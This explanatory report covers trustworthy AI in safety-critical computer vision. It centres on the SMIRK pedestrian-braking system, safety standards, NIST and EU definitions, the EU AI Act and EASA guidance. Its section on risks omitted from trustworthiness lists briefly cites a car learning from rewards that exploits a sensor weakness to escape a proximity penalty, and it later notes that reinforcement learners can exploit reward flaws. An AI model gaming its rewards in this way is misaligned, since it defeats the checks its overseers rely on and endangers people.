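# Trustworthy AI in Safety-Critical Computer Vision: What the Term Requires and What Safety Engineers Object To

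## Cameras in safety functions and the terms used to judge them

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence with properties that, according to whoever lists them, justify relying on it. These are chiefly robustness, safety and interpretability, but the list differs between official documents. A system is trustworthy if it deserves people's trust, whether or not they actually trust it. This distinction matters in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, because vision programs are now used to detect pedestrians in front of cars, runways in front of aircraft and tumours in mammograms, and their errors can injure people.

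The most widespread of these uses is probably automatic emergency braking. By December 2026 carmakers had fitted it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund. Sensors and software detect an imminent crash, and the system applies the brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. That description comes from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which also requires the system to react to pedestrians. The rule cites 6,272 pedestrian deaths on American roads in 2019 and reports that 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation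 Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests, and in November 2026 the regulator proposed giving large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to comply.

### From image to brakes

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the code, training images and full safety argument for SMIRK, a research pedestrian-braking system, so readers can study its inner workings. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn readers never to put it in a real vehicle. It controls the brakes of a simulated Audi A4 using a radar and one forward-facing camera, and processes ten images a second, each 752 by 480 pixels.

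*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes autonomous systems as working in four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. SMIRK fits this description reasonably well, and errors can arise at every stage.

The radar first tracks objects ahead and measures their relative speed. The software uses these measurements to estimate the time left before a collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep moving as they are. It sends the newest camera image to the vision software only if that time falls below four seconds. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the image never reaches the detector, so even a perfect detector could not help. The constant-motion assumption can also fail when someone waits at the roadside and then steps out. That person is not on a collision course until very late, so the system has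 less than four seconds to respond.

In the detection step that follows, an off-the-shelf YOLO neural network with about 7.5 million parameters proposes boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each a confidence score. SMIRK counts a box as a pedestrian if its score exceeds 0.448. A missed detection is a pedestrian the detector does not report, and a false alarm is a reported pedestrian where there is something else, such as a traffic cone, or nothing. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase missed detections. Engineers usually track this balance with recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports, and precision, the share of reported pedestrians that are real.

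A positive detection then has to pass two checks. First, a second network compresses the image and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK rejects the detection. Second, a few hand-written rules reject detections that defy common sense, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. These checks can stop a false alarm from triggering the brakes, but they can presumably also reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual, turning a correct detection into a miss. The image check runs only for objects at least 10 metres away, because Borg and colleagues found its results for close-up images highly unreliable. The two networks and the logic directly around them make up the vision component. A component-level evaluation judges only this part, while a system-level evaluation judges the whole car, including its radar,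 brakes, speed and driver.

If everything agrees, SMIRK brakes with full force.

A hazard is a state of the system that, in some circumstances, leads to harm. Borg and colleagues identified two for SMIRK: failing to brake for a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", which is braking for a false alarm. Ghost braking may only frighten the occupants on an empty road, but it can kill them if a lorry is close behind. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the car industry also considers controllability, which is whether anybody could still avert the harm. The SMIRK team considered a missed pedestrian highly controllable, since the driver can still brake, and ghost braking hardly controllable at all.

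The first rating looks generous. Rueß and Burton (2022), who also use emergency braking as their running example in *Safe AI*, point out that it has to work much faster than a human can react, which rules out falling back on the driver. Moreover, NHTSA's rule is meant for crashes in which drivers brake too little or not at all.

Specialists also disagree about false alarms. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) associate false alarms with reliability, because they interrupt service unnecessarily, and missed objects with safety. That division seems fair for a slow delivery robot, but the SMIRK team's view is more convincing for a car at speed. NHTSA is now asking the public for data on the safety risks of unexpected braking.

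### When an error matters

The same detection error can be harmless or harmful, depending on the circumstances. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK was designed for, the car travels 1.9 metres between images. Suppose the brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, a plausible figure on dry asphalt, and ignore the short delay before they take effect. The car then needs about 24 metres to stop. Four seconds before it would hit a pedestrian, it is 78 metres away, which leaves 54 metres to spare, or about 27 images. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one of those images, or even five, and then reports the pedestrian in the next, the car still stops in time.

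If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the detector responds to the first image, the car stops with just over a metre to spare. If the detector misses one image, the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h, and if it misses five in a row, at about 42 km/h.

The requirements for SMIRK reflect this. They allow the vision component to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. They also limit clusters of misses by requiring that, in 99 percent of all runs of five consecutive images, the component miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) generalises the idea by defining a hazardous misperception as a driving situation paired with a pattern of errors that would cause a crash in it. One such pattern might be missing something within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of images. A miss far from the car may be harmless,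 and the paper's safety argument counts only the hazardous patterns.

A car's speed also changes the outcome, even when the detector stays the same. In a simulation in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), a slow car needed fewer steps to stop, so a few mistaken "pedestrian" readings were enough to stop it. Raising recall while lowering precision also made the car more likely to stop when no pedestrian was there. The usual detector scores don't reflect these effects, since they count a missed car that is driving away the same as a missed car on a collision course. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weighted objects by distance, closest approach and time to collision, and compared nine detectors on a public driving dataset. Their ranking differed from the conventional one in several settings.

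Conversely, a car can be unsafe even when its detector is reliable and makes no error. Reliability is how consistently a component meets its specification under stated conditions. SMIRK's specification covers people in upright poses, and its designers state that it is not meant to work for pedestrians sitting or lying on the road. A vision component that always met this specification would not detect a person who had collapsed in the lane, and the car would run the person over unless the driver braked. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, deals with malfunctions. During its revision between 2016 and 2018, engineers recognised that a limitation of the equipment could defeat a safety goal "without any failure in any system of the vehicle", as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) recounts. The industry therefore wrote a separate standard for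 such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment in a stated context of use, though official definitions vary slightly. Koopman and Widen (2024) compare three standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* and note that ISO 26262 covers only harm to persons, while UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also covers damage to property and the environment. UL 4600 also addresses the vehicle's total risk, whereas the usual practice under ISO 26262 is to treat hazards one at a time.

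For a driving system, the stated context is called the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's covers only single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The US rule also sets limits. Its text in the Federal Register (November 2024), under the same title as NHTSA's document, requires pedestrian braking only above 10 and below 73 km/h. Koopman and Widen add that defining a domain does not keep a car inside it. A human driver is responsible for staying within the limits, but a vehicle without one has to detect when dusk or fog has put it outside them and respond in some acceptably safe way.

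A safety case documents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. SMIRK's safety case covers only the vision component but draws on 34 separate items, including requirements, data logs and test results.

### Threats and the properties paired with them

Documents on trustworthy AI tend to describe each threat as the lack of some property. Three of these properties matter for vision: robustness (against changed conditions and attacks), safety (against injury) and interpretability (against unexplained errors). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists both robustness without "unintended behaviour" and people's limited understanding of how machine learning applications behave among the main challenges in its guidance on machine learning.

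Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs change. The change may be accidental, as when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night. This is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images has changed but what counts as a pedestrian has not. Rain, a vibrating camera mount or a blurred lens can also cause one. Hodge and colleagues describe a subtler gap between the operational design domain and the part of it that the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, so no safety claim covers it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but if the training data include only a few pictures of it, the model may not have learned it. The safety claim would then cover a sign that the model cannot handle.

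The change may also be deliberate. An adversarial attack alters an image or an object to make the model err; Rueß and Burton mention attacks that change a single pixel. Engineers do not always treat accidents and attacks together, even though the same term covers both. ISO 21448 explicitly excludes attacks, so the SMIRK team, who followed it, gave security a low priority. Their robustness requirements concern the pose, size and appearance of pedestrians within the operational design domain. A braking system could meet all of these requirements and still fail when a pedestrian wears a jacket with an adversarial pattern printed on it.

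Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model gave an output. Many official documents call it "explainability". If SMIRK braked for a shadow, an investigator would want to know what in the image produced the score and whether the braking would happen again, but SMIRK's networks produce no explanations of their outputs. Borg and colleagues gave interpretability medium priority and reliability high priority. They had in mind an assessor of the safety argument as the person who needs to understand.

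Safety, the property paired with injury, is a little different from robustness and interpretability, which can describe a network on a test bench, because injury depends on speed, brakes and the people in the road.

The framing also omits some risks. The best known is that an AI might pursue aims of its own, a central worry in AI alignment research. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe a modest version: a car that learns from rewards and is penalised for driving too close to others might exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. The omission matters little for pedestrian braking, because a detector like SMIRK's is trained on labelled images and chooses no actions, but it would matter more for a system that learns to plan its own driving.

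Two other omissions apply directly to cars. The first is that drivers may pay less attention because they overestimate the assistance system, which Salay and colleagues note can reduce safety without any malfunction or misuse. The second is that a vehicle can cause harm by stopping when it cannot handle a situation. Koopman and Widen cite robotaxis in San Francisco that did this and obstructed emergency crews; the fire department reported 74 incidents of interference. Nobody could show that these incidents harmed a particular person, but delaying an ambulance is still a risk, and better detection scores alone would not remove it.

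### Why learned vision strains conventional assurance

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. For ordinary software, engineers follow an established process. They write down what the system must do, break this into requirements for each part, write code for each part, and check every step against the one before. ISO 26262 follows this pattern, but learned vision departs from it in three places.

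No one can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. "Identify pedestrians" works as a top-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting one. At the next level down, however, Salay and colleagues (2017) find no rule that separates people from everything else in an image. They argue that human categories of this kind can only partly be put into rules and also need examples. Partial rules do help. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, software can discard taller candidates. But engineers use machine learning here because they can't fully specify the task, so the lack of a complete specification is inherent in the method.

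The training examples then take the place of the specification, and they are a poor substitute. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a specification covers all cases of a kind, potentially infinitely many, whereas a training set covers only the cases it contains. The coverage can be thin, as in SMIRK. The simulator offered eight human figures, including one child, a boy, and one construction worker, a man. To keep training and test data separate, the team trained the detector on only three of the eight: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. The network learned the shape of a pedestrian from those three alone. The team held back the child and the construction worker for the final verification, which is the right way to find out whether the detector recognizes figures it was not trained on, but nothing in the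 code guarantees that it will.

Reading the code does not solve the problem either. ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques for software development, 34 of them for individual units of software. Salay and colleagues reviewed these and found that some, such as testing at boundary values, work on a neural network unchanged. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers follow a program step by step. Some no longer apply, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Retraining a network, even on the same data, can also produce a quite different internal structure, so engineers cannot simply carry over an earlier safety assessment.

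The remaining option is testing, which cannot be complete. Even with only 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of different images a camera of SMIRK's resolution could produce has about 869,000 digits. Most of these images are noise that would never appear on a road, but separating out the plausible ones would require a full specification, which nobody can write. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) also argues that engineers cannot fully verify perception because they cannot fully specify it, so testing remains incomplete. Tests yield an estimated error rate, with a statistical guarantee at best. This estimate may be least informative about dangerous situations, which matter most, because they tend to be rare in the data.

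Requirements for perception therefore cannot demand certainty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of requiring a car to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road, and concludes that no current perception system can do this "with probability 1". Under ISO 21448, developers may accept such limits but should reduce the remaining risk until it is no longer unreasonable. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough where the risk is high. They propose designing the surrounding system to tolerate the network's mistakes. One option is to train two pedestrian recognisers on different data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a possible error. Another is to let the learned component choose only from a fixed set of behaviours known to be safe.

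## How laws, standards and researchers define trustworthy AI

The best-known definition of trustworthy AI comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group on AI published in April 2019. The group considers AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and turns this definition into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines are voluntary, but European regulators have since built on them.

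"Robust" has two meanings in the guidelines. As one of the three main components, it has both a social and a technical side, and means roughly that the system should not cause unintended harm. Its meaning is narrower in the requirement called "technical robustness and safety", which covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and consistent behavior under the same conditions.

NIST, the American standards institute, published a different list in January 2023 in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is also voluntary. It describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST lists safety separately but not robustness, and instead covers accidental changes in conditions under validity and reliability, and adversarial attacks under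 security.

The shortest definition is in ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2022. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It also names characteristics that may contribute to trustworthiness, including robustness, safety, security and transparency, but which ones matter depends on the context.

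| | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) | ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trustworthy" means | Lawful, ethical and robust, by way of seven requirements | Having seven characteristics, weighed for the context of use | Able to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way |
| Robustness | One of three main components, and half of a requirement | Part of "valid and reliable"; attacks come under "secure and resilient" | One possible characteristic, separate from resilience and security |
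| Safety | The other half of that requirement | A characteristic of its own | One possible characteristic |
| Interpretability | Part of transparency, as "explainability" | A characteristic of its own | Mainly through transparency |

### The lists applied to one detector

SMIRK, the research braking system from the previous section, has a vision component that is allowed to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. This limit falls under "valid and reliable" on NIST's list. Meeting it isn't enough to show that the system is safe, because safety under the ISO definition NIST uses also depends on the car's speed and brakes. Resistance to a jacket with an adversarial pattern falls under "secure and resilient".

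The EU guidelines put all of this under one heading. A careful assessor would presumably raise the same points using either list, but a missing answer is easier to spot on NIST's list.

An assessor using the ISO definition must first decide whose expectations count. A pedestrian probably expects the car to brake whenever there is any doubt, while the driver of a lorry close behind expects it not to brake for a shadow. Some expectations also fail the definition's requirement that they be verifiable. Nobody can verify that a car will never hit anyone, but engineers can check on a test track or in a simulator whether a detector finds 93 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight. SMIRK might therefore be trustworthy to an engineer who has read its specification and untrustworthy to a pedestrian who assumes that it also detects people lying on the road.

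Some entries on the lists matter for preventing injury even though they seem unrelated to it. Fairness, for example, is usually a concern about hiring or lending software. But a reviewer who asked which people SMIRK might serve worst would find that the team trained its detector on three adult figures and no children. If the detector missed children more often than adults, it would be both unfair and dangerous.

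NIST also distinguishes explainability from interpretability, which most documents treat as one idea. Explainability concerns how a system arrives at its output, and interpretability concerns what the output means for the system's purpose. For SMIRK, an explanation would identify what in the image raised the score above the detection threshold. An interpretation would show an assessor how likely it is that a box with that score contains a person. An accident investigator would mostly want the explanation, while the engineer who sets the threshold needs the interpretation.

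### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, made part of this vocabulary binding. Article 1 gives the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as a purpose of the law, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The Act does not define "trustworthy", but it defines risk much as engineers do and applies its strictest technical requirements to "high-risk" systems.

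A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party approval under one of the product laws in Annex I. Most of the vision systems in this report are high-risk for the second reason.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but gives no numbers. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's level of accuracy and the metric they used. The maker of a pedestrian detector could presumably choose recall, precision or a score that gives more weight to nearby pedestrians, and that choice may determine which of two detectors looks better. The Commission must encourage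 benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually narrow the choice.

High-risk systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Under the article, one way to achieve this is redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, which resembles the error-tolerant design that Salay and colleagues propose for cars. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate". The Act thus separates accidents from attacks, as NIST does. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

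Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Good documentation could meet much of this requirement, even if nobody can explain why the network scored a particular image as it did. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Panigutti and colleagues, who analysed the Commission's 2021 draft and concluded that the law neither requires explainable AI nor bans black boxes.

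Human oversight is the requirement that varies most in how well it fits different vision systems. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A radiologist can take a second look at a mammogram that the software has marked as suspicious, but a driver cannot review an emergency stop that has to begin before a human could react. Oversight of a braking system can only take slower forms, such as a warning light when the camera is dirty, a way to switch the system off, or engineers at the manufacturer who follow up reports of ghost braking.

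### Why cars and aircraft take another route

None of these articles applies directly to a car's pedestrian detector. Products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Section B covers cars and aviation, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from almost all of the Act. The rule that classifies the system as high-risk still applies, as do a rule on testing in real-world conditions and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under an authority's supervision, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

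The amending articles insert nearly the same sentence into one sector law after another. In the amendment to the EU's vehicle safety regulation, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts implementing acts on AI safety components in vehicles. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the equivalent for vehicle type approval, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* the one for civil aviation. The Commission therefore has to consider Article 15 when it writes vehicle rules, and a carmaker complies with those rules without having to prove that its detector complies with Article 15 itself.

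The reason is that these sectors already have approval procedures and authorities. For aviation, the lawmakers wanted to add the requirements without disturbing the existing system of certification and enforcement. However, "taken into account" is a weak instruction. On its face, it would allow the Commission to copy Article 15 into vehicle law almost word for word, or to conclude that the existing tests for emergency braking are already sufficient.

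The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the law. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). High-risk uses in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before, mainly because the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were late.

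| Vision system | Legal route | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Vehicle law, through Articles 107 and 109 | Since 27 July 2026 the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account in new vehicle rules; they do not bind the carmaker directly |
| Runway camera in an aircraft | Aviation law, through Article 108 | The same, from the same date; EASA has proposed detailed specifications |
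| Cancer-screening tool | The AI Act itself, alongside medical device law | Requirements apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned |
| Camera that stops an industrial machine when someone comes close | Machinery law, since the Omnibus moved it to Section B | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European intelligent transport partnership ERTICO, gives August 2028 as the start of high-risk obligations for vehicle safety components. This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(2), which exempts cars from those obligations, though the date is right for Section A products.

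A screening tool that is on the market before August 2028 has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and further units of the same model can stay on sale. It's debatable whether retraining the network on new images would count as such a change. From an engineering standpoint it probably should, because retraining can alter a network considerably. But providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

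The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether a product's AI is high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, as pedestrian braking clearly does. AI used only for convenience or user assistance does not qualify, and ERTICO takes this to separate driver comfort clearly from safety-critical control. But the next paragraph of the same article also covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Software that keeps a car in its lane so that the driver can relax would most likely count, because a malfunction could steer the car into a barrier.

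That second test refers to "failure or malfunctioning", which leaves the same gap for learned vision as ISO 26262 does. The gap doesn't matter for pedestrian braking, which is already a safety component because of its purpose, but it might matter for a comfort feature.

The amendment's preamble lists the AI-specific risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. Most of these risks are the lack of a desirable property. The list does not include injury, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union leave to the product laws that the AI Act is supposed to complement without duplicating.

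### EASA's attempt at a certifiable requirement

EASA has gone furthest in turning "trustworthy" into something an applicant can pass or fail. Its Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, sets out guidance in four "building blocks" for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them.

The trustworthiness analysis is compulsory for every application. The applicant describes the system and then assesses its safety, security and ethics. EASA says that aviation already requires the safety and security assessments and that their principles stay the same, although AI calls for extra guidance. The ethics assessment draws on the expert group's seven requirements, which an annex adapts to aviation in 27 pages of questions. The longest set, on diversity and fairness, runs to eight pages. The set on technical robustness and safety runs to five, but the document covers most of the technical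 work elsewhere.

Much of it is in the second block, AI assurance. EASA accepts that conventional, requirements-based assurance does not work for the parts that learn, and adds "learning assurance". Applicants must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, works on data it has not seen before and is robust. Much of the evidence concerns the data, mainly whether they are correct, complete and representative. This block also requires the system to record data so that engineers can monitor its safety in service and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

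The third block, human factors, deals with the people who use the system. EASA calls explainability a key property for any safety-related AI system, a stronger position than the AI Act's, but it distinguishes between audiences. A developer or investigator needs to know how the model works inside, while a pilot on approach needs a short, relevant piece of information at the right moment, without distracting details about the network.

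The last block, AI safety risk mitigation, is meant to address the risk that remains if applicants can't understand the AI's inner workings well enough to meet every objective in the other blocks. Such a block is unusual in a certification document because including it means accepting that the evidence may be insufficient.

EASA applies learning assurance to the "AI/ML constituent", which is the learned model plus the conventional processing before and after it. This is nearly the same as SMIRK's vision component. The aircraft as a whole still goes through the established requirements-based process, so the applicant has to connect separate procedures for the component and the system.

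EASA's strictness depends partly on whether a person or the AI acts. At Level 1, the AI only informs or advises and a person decides and acts, as with a camera that shows the pilot where the runway is. At Level 2, the AI can choose and perform actions itself, but the user can override it at any time. At Level 3, it acts with remote supervision or none. SMIRK brakes on its own, so it would be at least Level 2 on this scale, and arguably Level 3, because a full-force stop may be over before the driver can intervene.

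The other factor is what happens if the function fails. Aviation grades hardware and software by assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For now, EASA does not accept supervised learning, which trains on labelled images, in items at levels A or B, and it limits learning from unlabelled data to level D. Engineers can normally assign a lower level to one part if an independent part backs it up, but EASA rules this out for items within an AI constituent. A learned runway detector could therefore support a landing, but the most critical items would have to be conventional. EASA worked through a landing-camera example of this kind with the company Daedalean. EASA says it will revisit the limits as experience grows.

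Safety engineers would recognise this approach, because it requires more evidence when the potential harm is greater. EASA describes the paper, which is not a rule, as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, and admits that current technology may be unable to meet some of them.

Binding rules are coming slowly. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA presents it as the response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements for the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers, and as a framework that could later extend to other areas. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and build this generic framework into the rules for each area. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation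 authorities, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal among its recent work but not a second. The Omnibus has extended the "taken into account" clause to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law, a change the lawmakers call a technical correction.

Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper appeared on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper in its current plan. It adds Level 3 systems, for which the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds rule-based AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Adding reinforcement learning matters because a system can exploit flaws in its rewards, a risk that most lists of trustworthy AI properties leave out.

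The September paper also illustrates how the framework might apply to tools used on the ground, such as a vision model that looks for cracks in an airline's X-ray images of aircraft parts. If an inspector fully and independently checks everything the model produces, the tool may not need formal qualification. If the airline relies on the model's output without such a check, the tool has to qualify at a level that matches the risk. The paper also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

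EASA has changed how it summarizes its framework. The September paper lists the main themes as AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics and societal acceptance. Risk mitigation, one of the four blocks in 2024, is no longer a heading, and explainability now has its own heading. The content may have changed less than the labels, but the revision shows that these lists change even within one agency.

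EASA has gathered aviation professionals' opinions on ethics and AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, reports that ECA, the association of European pilots, wants the workings of AI systems to be transparent and open to scrutiny, especially after a failure. ECA objects to "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, and adds that calling a system "AI" does not justify less control. If regulators took this position literally, it would exclude most of today's vision networks. EASA is more permissive because it allows applicants to compensate for what they cannot explain.

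### What researchers mean by the word

Safety is well established in the official lists but much less prominent in the research on trustworthiness that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed. They searched the proceedings of two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to September 2025, and found 241 articles with the word "trustworthiness" in the main text. After removing six extended abstracts, they screened the remaining 235 and kept the 43 that defined, measured or modelled trustworthiness, or made it a main theme of the discussion. They excluded articles that merely called for it.

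Three researchers then coded the articles by hand. Their initial agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). After they discussed their differences and recoded, kappa rose to 0.91. Some of that increase presumably reflects the discussion itself, so the final figure is better evidence that the team reached a shared reading than that other researchers would reach the same one independently.

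They compared the 43 articles with the characteristics in the ISO vocabulary. Transparency came up in 21, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness in four, and safety and reliability in three each. Apart from one mathematical treatment, the articles did not use system safety as a prominent measure of trustworthiness, even though the EU and NIST both treat it as a key component. Mehrotra and colleagues wonder whether safety is too vague in these debates for anyone to establish that a system has it, and whether it makes sense to study trustworthiness without safety.

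AIES and FAccT are conferences on ethics, fairness and accountability, and engineers who study braking systems or aircraft mostly publish elsewhere. The sample's application categories include healthcare, finance, hiring, courts and face recognition, but not driving or aviation. A search for "trustworthiness" also misses authors who do the same work and call it safety or dependability. The review is therefore good evidence of how one influential community uses the word, but it doesn't show whether anyone neglected safety in building a particular system. Its count of topics also doesn't measure how well the three papers on safety dealt with the subject.

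More worryingly, 34 of the 43 articles did not explicitly verify or validate anything. Verification here means producing objective evidence that a system has a given property, and validation means doing so under real conditions of use. The ISO definition of trustworthiness includes verifiability, so by that standard most of these articles discuss the concept without its central condition. Of the nine that did check something, five relied on surveys. The figure of 34 depends less on the choice of conferences, although a philosophical article on what trust means may have nothing to validate.

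The reviewers also noticed that researchers disagree about what makes a system trustworthy. Some base trustworthiness on transparency, meaning that people can see how the system reaches its results. Others base it on demonstrated reliability, regardless of how the system works internally. For pedestrian detectors, the two criteria could easily lead to different choices. One detector might be easy to explain but miss one pedestrian in ten, while another might miss one in a hundred for reasons nobody understands. The official lists include both properties, but a carmaker can't choose between these detectors from a list alone.

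Several of the studies were about trustworthiness but measured trust, using rating scales or recording how often participants accepted the AI's answer. Such results can help a designer who worries that drivers will rely on a system too much. But drivers' ratings of automatic emergency braking will mostly reflect ordinary trips on which it never had to act, so a system that fails to see pedestrians at night could still get excellent ratings.

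## Objections from safety engineering and philosophy

Critics of the term "trustworthy AI" often start with the word "trust". Assaad, of the Australian National University's School of Engineering, argues in *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?* that a policy cannot help anyone reach a goal it leaves undefined. The EU AI Act, Australia's framework for AI in government, a UN initiative and an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked all promote trustworthy AI. Assaad finds no definition of trust in any of them and concludes that they risk "shooting without a target".

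This conclusion seems too strong when applied to the AI Act. Providers have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and oversight, but they don't have to show that anyone trusts their product. The requirements would stay the same if the word "trustworthy" were removed. The objection has more force against voluntary documents, because a company can call its detector trustworthy based on whichever items it chose to check.

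In Assaad's own view, trust in a technology rests on confidence that people can use it safely and reliably for its intended purpose. If so, "trustworthy" adds little to "safe and reliable", and the relationship between safety and reliability matters a lot. Safety engineers have thought about this relationship for decades, but their best-developed arguments are against a related umbrella term, "AI safety", or their own profession's definition of safety. These arguments count against "trustworthy AI" only where its lists of properties contain the same mistake.

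### How far "safety" has spread

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm expand in meaning. In the 1970s, bullying meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. The word later came to cover milder behaviour, such as a single unintentional act, and new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online.

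Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same has happened to "safety". They start from the engineering definition, which covers only harm to people, property or the environment. In AI, the word has expanded to include systemic injustice and human extinction. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, counted discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The word now also covers effects less severe than death, injury and severe trauma, such as those on people's moods and emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli think much of this expansion is due to the technology itself, since older machines could not affect the feelings of millions of people through conversation.

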